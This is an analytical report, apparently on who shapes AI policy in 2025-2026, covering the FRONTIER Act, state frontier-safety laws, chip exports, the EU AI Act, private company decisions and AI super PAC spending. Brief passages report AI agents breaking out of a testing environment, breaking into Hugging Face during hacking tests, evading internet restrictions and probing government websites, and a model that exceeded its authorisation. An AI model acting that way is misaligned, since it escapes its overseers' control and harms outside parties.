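On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would impose federal safety duties on large developers and ban state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

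Reports differed on whether existing state laws would survive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier safety laws. Trahan's office had written that the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Because Trahan sponsored the draft, the office's document is better evidence of what the draft was meant to do.

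The preemption clause quickly drew opposition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, Fiefia among them, signed a letter against it. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft a disaster that large technology companies were celebrating. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but harmful on balance because of its preemption clause.

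The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts of the draft that dealt with the Commerce Department, then introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those that have spent $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

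The revised preemption clause applied to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their other powers, including the power to pass laws protecting children. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, and these are the state laws most relevant to frontier models. The sponsors also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to both.

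Trahan's office attributed the narrower clause to comments on the draft. Because the objections came first and the sponsors acknowledged them, there is reasonable evidence that the critics had influence. The influence of developers is harder to judge. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law, whose main requirements include tests for severe risks and outside audits, according to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The FRONTIER Act also includes audits, but OpenAI influenced that provision only if the sponsors got the idea from the company or kept it because of the company's support.

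The nonprofit Fathom can plausibly claim credit for part of the FRONTIER Act. It had promoted licensed outside verifiers in California before they appeared in the federal draft, and its chief executive praised the bill for including them. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes him and other supporters but no developers.

Accidents also helped the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes co-sponsor Erin Houchin on an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. If that failure persuaded legislators to vote for the bill, the developer had negative power over them in Dahl's sense.

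On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override only state laws less protective than itself. The June draft had instead set a maximum for state laws. Lau and colleagues write, citing Politico, that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

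State lawmakers and safety groups had asked that stronger state laws be allowed to survive, and the new version would do that. But Trahan made the change after her party had won both houses of Congress, when she needed Republican votes in the House much less, so the letter from the 203 lawmakers may have mattered less than the new majority.

Neither version is close to becoming law. The June draft was never introduced as a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and is still waiting in Energy and Commerce. Trahan has released only a summary of the new version. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It is therefore too early to count the FRONTIER Act as a win or a loss for anyone.

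### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Developers disagreed about California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. After the legislature amended it, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

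A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so model size cannot have been his whole objection to SB 1047. SB 53 was much milder. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its author, Scott Wiener, removed an audit requirement before the final vote.

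Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Technology trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead. OpenAI got part of what it wanted, because the law allows the state to accept federal standards in place of its own. SB 53 also omits the duties that companies opposed to state regulation had fought hardest in the 2024 bill. If we counted only which bills passed, we would miss this change and conclude that those companies won in 2024 and lost in 2025.

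New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

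OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, after she had negotiated the changes. Their approval is therefore weak evidence of what they would have accepted in June. Hochul's drafts and the companies' messages to her office would be better evidence. She signed the act little more than a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, so the order did not deter her.

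Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a transparency law for the largest models, in May 2026. This made Illinois the third large state willing to regulate developers, at a time when the White House was trying to stop states from doing so. The law's passage does not show whether developers lost, because a company may prefer a third law that resembles the first two to one that differs. This report leaves SB 315 out of the scores for lack of a record of what each developer wanted from the final text.

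Two Californian bills on outside checks are also unscored. SB 813 proposed independent bodies to certify AI models, and some protection in lawsuits for certified developers. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. Neither became law in 2025. SB 813 is still relevant to who initiates policy, because Fathom supported it and the FRONTIER Act later used a similar idea. A researcher who counted only enacted laws would have recorded SB 813 as a failure and missed this connection.

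Industry groups have also lost in smaller states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, testified against SB 5, a broad Connecticut AI bill, in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it. The conflict is clearer than in most of the frontier cases because the association openly opposed a bill that the legislature passed, though a trade group's letter does not show how much any one developer cared about the outcome.

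### Nvidia's H200 chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed that decision in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Lau and colleagues write that Huang had lobbied for months.

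The best evidence that Nvidia had influence is that the administration changed its position after first restricting a weaker chip. But Sacks also argued that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and the government gained a share of the sales. Without Huang, Trump might have reached the same decision later or on different terms. The reversal suggests that Nvidia had some influence, but it doesn't show how much.

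Others in the AI industry disagreed with Nvidia. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had long argued for stricter limits on chip sales to China. Microsoft had supported a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the defence bill, as it had preemption. Nvidia therefore prevailed over two of its large customers as well as critics in both parties. This fits Grant McConnell's view that private interests each control their own field.

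Nvidia got permission to sell chips to Chinese buyers but few of the benefits it had expected. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Researchers using the decisional method would record a complete victory for Nvidia if they ended their study in December 2025.

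Congress could still reverse the policy. After Huang's resignation and return in November, members of both parties tried to attach export limits to the next defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought Congress might act before the new members arrived. As of 1 December, lawmakers were still circulating drafts.

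Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had itself tightened one rule on 16 November, addressing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The change followed press reports about Nvidia's Chinese customers, so the department may have acted to limit the damage from those reports or to persuade Congress that a stricter law was unnecessary.

### The European Union

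The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the models with codes of conduct, and the French developer Mistral argued for regulating uses of AI instead of the models. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the December 2023 agreement included them in a lighter form than Parliament had proposed.

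OpenAI had made a narrower request. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* later published, it argued that general-purpose systems should not automatically count as "high-risk", the category with the law's heaviest duties. The final law put them in a category of their own. This matches OpenAI's request, but other companies and several governments had made similar arguments.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Companies had far more access than their critics, but the binding duties survived. A count of meetings cannot show what anyone asked for, and some companies asked for different things.

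In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems by two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In November the Commission nevertheless proposed a delay for high-risk systems, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Digital rights groups opposed it, but the law took effect in July 2026 and moved the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028.

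The Commission's change of mind makes influence plausible, but the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards companies needed were late. The duties for general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place, so companies that use AI in hiring or medical devices gained more from the delay than companies that train frontier models.

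The developers also responded differently to the model duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting them. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

### Scoring the decisions twice

The table gives the participants and result for each of the ten decisions. The fifth column shows which developers' stated positions won or lost. "In part" means a developer got some of what it asked for. The last column shows the result of a stricter test based on Dahl's condition of conflicting preferences.

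| Decision | Who sought it | Who opposed it | What happened | First count: developers' positions | Second count: developers united against another group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, 2023 | European Parliament | France, Germany, Italy | Adopted in lighter form | Won in part: OpenAI, Mistral | No |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Legislature, safety groups | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Governor vetoed it | Won: OpenAI, Google, Meta. Lost: xAI's owner | No |
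| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | White House, House Republicans | States, Anthropic | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Won: Anthropic. Lost: OpenAI, Google | No |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Its author, Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Governor signed it | Won: Anthropic. In part: OpenAI | No |
| Preemption in the defence bill, December 2025 | White House, technology companies | States, members of both parties | Congress left it out | Lost: companies in the coalition | Possibly |
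| Executive order on state laws, December 2025 | White House | States, privacy groups | Trump signed it, but state laws remained | Won in part: OpenAI, Google | No |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Nvidia | Members of both parties, Anthropic | Trump allowed them | Lost: Anthropic | No |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Legislature | Technology trade groups | Governor signed it on condition of amendments | Won: OpenAI, Anthropic | No |
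| Utah HB 286, early 2026 | Its author | White House | Died in the state Senate | No stated position recorded | No |
| EU Omnibus delay, July 2026 | Commission, European companies | Digital rights groups | High-risk duties delayed, model duties kept | Won in part: Mistral | No |

By the first count, at least one developer got all or part of what it wanted in seven of the ten decisions. This is not strong evidence on its own that developers shape AI policy, because at least one developer was also denied all or part of what it wanted in eight of them. If partial results are left out, developers won four decisions and lost four. Two decisions count as both wins and losses because developers were on opposite sides.

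The loose count therefore makes a group look more successful when its members disagree. If OpenAI opposes a bill and Anthropic supports it, one of them will win whether or not the bill passes, so "developers" will appear to have won. Counting losses in the same table would support the opposite conclusion.

By the second count, the developers' record falls from seven wins in ten to no wins in one possible test. Only the defence bill might qualify, and the developers in the coalition lost. Even that case is doubtful, because Anthropic had opposed the earlier ban on state laws and may not have joined the coalition.

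The second count shows only that these decisions do not test developers' power as a single group, so it is not evidence that they are weak. They may have agreed on other matters so completely, or so early, that no one proposed anything they all opposed. The milder California and New York laws are consistent with this, because legislators could have removed provisions they expected developers to fight. Counting final decisions cannot detect such influence, as New Haven's redevelopment commission showed.

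Dahl's condition works better for narrower groups. OpenAI, Google and Meta won a clear conflict with California's legislature over SB 1047, but OpenAI and Google lost one with the states over the ten-year ban. Anthropic and Nvidia disagreed about chip exports, and Nvidia won. These cases are proper tests, but there are too few to calculate a success rate for any company.

The White House provides the most tests of influence, because it took a specific position on five of the decisions and another group wanted something different each time. It won three: the executive order, the H200 sales and the Utah bill. It lost both attempts to get preemption through Congress. Trump could decide on the executive order and the H200 sales himself, so those wins reflect his legal authority and show little about whether he could overcome resistance. Utah was the White House's only win in a legislature.

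### Different winners in different issue areas

The winners differed by issue area. On preemption, state officials and their allies in Congress defeated the White House and some of the largest developers, though the administration then made progress against individual states. On state safety laws, legislators imposed duties, but companies and governors kept them light. Nvidia and the White House prevailed on chip exports, at least until Congress acts. In the EU, Parliament secured the rules for general-purpose models, and companies later won a delay to other rules.

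These outcomes are closer to pluralism than to Mills's power elite, because no company or official won in every area. Congress matters more than Mills would have expected, since it twice refused a policy that the president and several of the richest companies wanted. David Riesman's idea of veto groups fits these refusals well but fits the H200 decision badly, because critics in both parties could not stop the sales.

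The contents of the laws support pluralism less strongly. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all rely on safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Legislators made these documents public and, in some versions, subject to audit, but they let each company propose its own tests and limits within any minimum the government sets. A company that fails to block a law can therefore still write much of what the law enforces.

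The next Congress may test whether developers can win when they agree, which these ten decisions do not. Under floor preemption, a developer would face federal duties and any stricter state ones, which is the patchwork the industry has been trying to avoid. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted one national approach, as Keith reports. A vote on floor preemption would provide the test if Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing it while state officials and House Democrats insisted on it.

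## Which AI decisions are made inside companies?

All ten decisions in the table above went before a legislature, a president or a European institution. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development, and later that year OpenAI stopped and restarted training. Neither company needed a public body's approval, so a researcher who counted only public decisions would miss these decisions.

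### The second face of power

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the general objection to Dahl's method in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). A may have power over B by openly taking part in a decision that harms B, or by sustaining values and procedural rules that keep an issue from coming up for public decision. They thought that sociologists such as Hunter saw neither face of power, and that political scientists such as Dahl saw only the first. They later called the second "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues.

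They had in mind cases like New Haven's school budget. Dahl had noted that the city's leading businessmen mainly wanted low taxes, and that mayors appointed businessmen to the Board of Finance to keep their confidence. He did not study the board's decisions or how they affected the schools. If school officials knew that the board would never pay for a new programme, they had little reason to propose it, so nobody would have had to veto it.

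Bachrach and Baratz thought the redevelopment commission might likewise have stayed silent because Mayor Lee proposed nothing its members would fight. They added that people can dominate a city without conspiring or even knowing that they do, because nobody has seriously challenged them. So Dahl's fifty interviewees may have been telling the truth when they gave no hint of a secret group.

This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Wolfinger (1971) replied in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that the idea rested on unrealistic assumptions and required data that researchers could seldom get. He thought even the data they could get would not support sensible conclusions about who had power.

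Wolfinger's best evidence was Bachrach and Baratz's own book on Baltimore, which defined a nondecision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. He pointed out that, by this definition, decision-makers make a nondecision every time they win. The book's examples included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even a business association's support for racial integration, which counted because it divided militant Black activists from middle-class ones. A researcher who counts both helping and obstructing a group as suppression will find suppression everywhere.

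Wolfinger also cited a study of Seattle, where most of the leading businessmen, the supposed elite, favoured a "right-to-work" law that would have weakened unions. They were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal failed, so fear of other people's reactions can restrain the rich as well as the poor.

The two sides were closer than this suggests. In his *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”* (1971), Wolfinger agreed that researchers who study only open conflict miss many exercises of power. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that Bachrach and Baratz had attacked only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. He adds that Dahl revised his definition of power in 1976 to focus on whether A's preferences change B's behaviour. This makes it easier to include cases where B acts on a guess about how A will react.

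Another critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), distinguishes covert control from a general bias in the political system, which Bachrach and Baratz had treated as one thing. If a developer privately persuaded a committee chair to cancel a hearing on AI training, that would be covert control, and messages or witnesses might reveal it. An example of general bias is the custom that American companies can generally release software without a licence. AI developers benefit from this custom, but it predates them, and benefiting from it does not prove that they have exercised power.

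Comparing similar places is one way to find an issue that officials have kept off the agenda. In 1971 the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why Gary, Indiana, a city dominated by U.S. Steel, had regulated air pollution years later than a neighbouring steel town. The power theorist Steven Lukes later used the case to argue that people may submit to something that harms them. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed the steelworkers faced no choice between clean air and jobs. If they did, they might have stayed silent because they reluctantly preferred jobs to clean air.

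The European Union has adopted binding duties for the most capable AI models, so a legislature can take up the matter. The US Congress has passed no such duties, but comparing the two does not show whether developers prevented them or most members of Congress simply opposed them.

### Deferring to business without being asked

Charles Lindblom, who wrote *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953) with Dahl, explained why officials might avoid an issue even when no company has lobbied them. Governments depend on companies to invest but cannot order them to. According to a 1978 review of Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books, governments therefore offer subsidies, tax rebates, tariffs and publicly funded research, and businesses can threaten to perform poorly if they do not get what they want.

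Businesses often do not need to threaten governments to prevent a reform. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises a later article in which Lindblom argued that the punishment for many reforms is automatic. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers would cut jobs and investors would move their money because it paid them to, whether or not they wanted to punish the government. Political parties foresee this, so they do not propose the reform.

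Lindblom's theory also covers decisions that companies make without public approval, such as where to build, what technology to develop and how to organise the work. Dahl came to share some of this concern. *Neo-Pluralism* recounts that by 1982 his list of the defects of pluralist democracies included the power of private organisations to distort the public agenda and wrongly take over public functions. Deciding how much risk the public should bear from a new AI model is arguably a public function.

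Governments must defer more to companies when investment can easily go elsewhere. A company can build its next data centre in another state, but moving a research laboratory away from San Francisco would be harder because many of the people who can do the work live there. A developer that stopped selling in California to avoid a safety law would lose a very large market. Lindblom's theory therefore predicts that governments will defer more over data centres than over safety reports.

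The theory applies to AI companies as well as to governments. A developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose customers, investors and staff, even if the rivals don't want to punish it for being careful. Anthropic made its most controversial policy change in response to this problem.

### Four decisions on the record

A company's decision about what to do with its own model is a private decision, not a nondecision. The nondecision, if there is one, is that no legislature has considered whether the company should decide alone. The following cases show who took part in private decisions and what pressure came before them.

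**Anthropic's pledge to pause.** Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Under a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the policy's earlier amendment rule, the company's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, before approving changes, but it did not need any public official's agreement.

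The condition about competitors suggests that competition was the main pressure. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but that order arose from a dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use Claude, and only the dates connect the two events.

Anthropic later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The company was still willing to pause work after the rewrite, but the rewrite gave outsiders less basis for complaint if the company chose not to.

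**OpenAI's pauses.** In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published investigations of the attack two days before that run restarted, but OpenAI decided when to restart it.

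In a later incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever the models could use tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

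By September OpenAI was also under political pressure. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. These inquiries may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the incidents alone gave it a reason to stop. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

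*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and acted on the result.

Public officials had nevertheless influenced who inside OpenAI could make such a decision. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a release. If the committee ordered the shelving, the officials deserve some credit for it. If managers made the decision, they may have expected the committee to object or thought that selling an unreliable model was bad business.

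**Outside evaluators.** On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The pledge could change how companies make the other decisions described here, because evaluators inside a company might learn of a problem before its managers announce it. But a company that can choose its evaluators, dismiss them or stop them from publishing would keep most of its control.

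Seventeen days later, the White House Accord included an outside auditor or evaluator among its checks. Amodei's pledge may have influenced the Accord, but the FRONTIER Act had already proposed outside audits in July, so the order of events does not show where the idea came from.

In these cases, the documented pressure came from competitors, accidents and investigators. The public had no formal role. This may change now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, though shareholders will not necessarily favour caution, since they would have a reason to object to a pause that lowered the share price.

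### How company practice became law

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. The nonprofit now called METR had helped develop the idea of such policies, so it did not come from developers alone. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In these documents, each company lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them.

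Governments then asked for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to publish them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The next year, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. New York and Illinois passed similar laws.

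One reading of this history is that developers determined the rules. They wrote the first frameworks, the laws required roughly what they were already doing, and companies with a published framework could comply more cheaply than those without one. The other is that legislators had no workable alternative. AI models change quickly, and legislators did not know enough to write detailed tests, so they required companies to follow the best existing practice.

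OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, but even that bill relied on safety plans written by developers. Legislators evidently chose this approach when they were willing to offend large companies, which supports the second reading.

But the second reading does not explain why the final state laws left out audits and New York's proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The ban would have made something like the strongest promise from Seoul legally binding, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act presumably thought audits could work. The lack of alternatives can explain why developers write the frameworks, but the companies' objections, or legislators' expectation of them, better explain why the duties around the frameworks are so light.

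A binding framework also constrains a company less if the company can change it. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had in any case published a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it could drop the pledge to pause without violating SB 53. The pledge would have been much harder to drop if it had been in a statute.

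Legislators have begun to look at decisions made further inside the companies. Companies now mostly decide for themselves how to use AI to build new models, but Congress will have to consider the issue if Lori Trahan's November version of the FRONTIER Act advances.

### The case for private governance

A private decision can still be a good one. OpenAI could stop a training run as soon as it discovered a problem, whereas Congress has spent more than a year arguing about preemption. Someone who wants governments to make more of these decisions has to show that governments would make them better.

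Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central government regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons. Developers update their models almost weekly. Several laws and proposals defined advanced models by the computing power used to train them, and failed to cover a new generation of "reasoning" models that were among the most capable. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold also tends to cover more companies, including smaller ones. Ball would therefore regulate companies, including their internal practices, instead of individual models.

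Under his proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that joined and met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

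Political economists have long worried that a regulated industry will come to control its regulator, a process called capture. Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. A large company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while each voter loses too little to fight it. Regulators also often depend on the industry for technical knowledge. Dickinson concludes that companies such as Google are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

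If he is right, moving a decision from a company to an agency may hide the company's influence instead of reducing it. However, capture is also a danger in Ball's system, because developers could favour whichever private body asked the least of them. Ball recognises this problem and includes safeguards to prevent it. A company that wanted no oversight could stay out, but it would lose the legal protection. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promoted this kind of system to legislators, so he was an advocate in the debate as well as an analyst.

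Dickinson thinks courts can handle AI mostly through existing law, including the right to sue for harm. Ball would limit that right in exchange for oversight by private inspectors. The choice between them depends on whether courts can identify a developer's mistakes after an accident better than inspectors can find them beforehand. Compensation might also be of little use after a serious enough accident.

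Ball wants the government to authorise and oversee the private bodies, so he is not defending the way companies made the decisions of 2026. Under his system, someone other than OpenAI could have judged whether its new safeguards were good enough.

### Employees as a check

Employees often learn of a company's decisions before anyone outside does, and the best AI researchers are hard to replace. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Few outside groups have changed a decision at an AI company so quickly.

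However, the staff used this power to bring back a chief executive, not to slow him down. Many had a financial interest in the outcome because a sale of employees' shares was planned. Employees who own shares may gain from fast development even if they worry about its risks. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a military AI project, and Google let the contract lapse. Losing that contract was far easier for Google than stopping the training of its main model would be for a leading developer.

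In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote a letter about the pace of AI development, titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's essay, with nearly the same title, followed in September. The letter came first, and its wording suggests a connection, so both of Dahl's conditions for influence may hold. But the Hugging Face attack also came before the essay, and Amodei had his own reasons for wanting rivals to slow down with him. Managers who saw drafts of the essay, or staff who discussed the letter with him, could say whether the letter changed what he was willing to promise.

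Resigning is a more drastic form of pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Such a resignation can attract attention, but it also removes a critic from internal discussions. One departure is unlikely to stop a training run unless colleagues follow or the person leaving reveals something outsiders can act on.

Legal protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter more than letters. An employee who can safely report a hidden danger to a regulator does not need to persuade the chief executive or most of the staff. SB 53 includes this protection, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped it.

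## Does money decide AI policy?

Employees also limited how much AI money went into the 2026 elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules, and planned to give another $25 million. He dropped the second gift amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit.

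A few people with technology fortunes pay for much of American AI politics. They can try to influence policy by helping sympathetic candidates win office, or by paying for lobbying and expert advice to officials.

### The two networks

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. Brockman's $25 million came from him and his wife Anna, not from OpenAI. The network supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt the White House's preemption plan, according to the progressive news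 site Common Dreams.

Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, appeared a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The associated nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own.

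Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First from spending Anthropic's money on elections. This condition restricts Public First less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for its staff and issue campaigns, Public First can use other donors' money to support candidates.

Leading the Future's advertisements often left AI out. In Texas, for example, they praised a Republican candidate as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A candidate who wins with such advertisements does not learn from the win what voters want done about AI.

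Public records of who paid are also incomplete. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

### What the win rates leave out

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. NDTV Profit reported these figures in the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races still had no declared winner. Its final total could be anywhere from 39 to 43 wins, depending on whether the 41 included those two races.

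The two sums add up to $117 million, but the tracking website Tech Influence Watch found that all AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races. The larger total probably includes spending the tracker leaves out. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress.

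Leading the Future's success rate was 85 per cent and Public First's was 59 per cent. These rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that money had no effect, and that candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning a safe seat and a 50 per cent chance of winning a contested one. If 38 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats, we would expect about 41 wins, 36 in safe seats and five in contested ones. If only four of Public First's 17 were in safe seats, we would expect about ten wins. These totals match the networks' actual records, so both networks could have achieved them without changing the result of any race.

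The table therefore shows only contested general elections. It covers five of the closest races that Sataua examined.

| Race | Candidate backed by Leading the Future or its allies | Candidate backed by Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican), $4.8 million | None | Graham lost, 46.7 to 51.1 per cent |
| Nebraska, Senate | None | Pete Ricketts (Republican), $274,000 | Ricketts won, 50.3 to 43.7 per cent |
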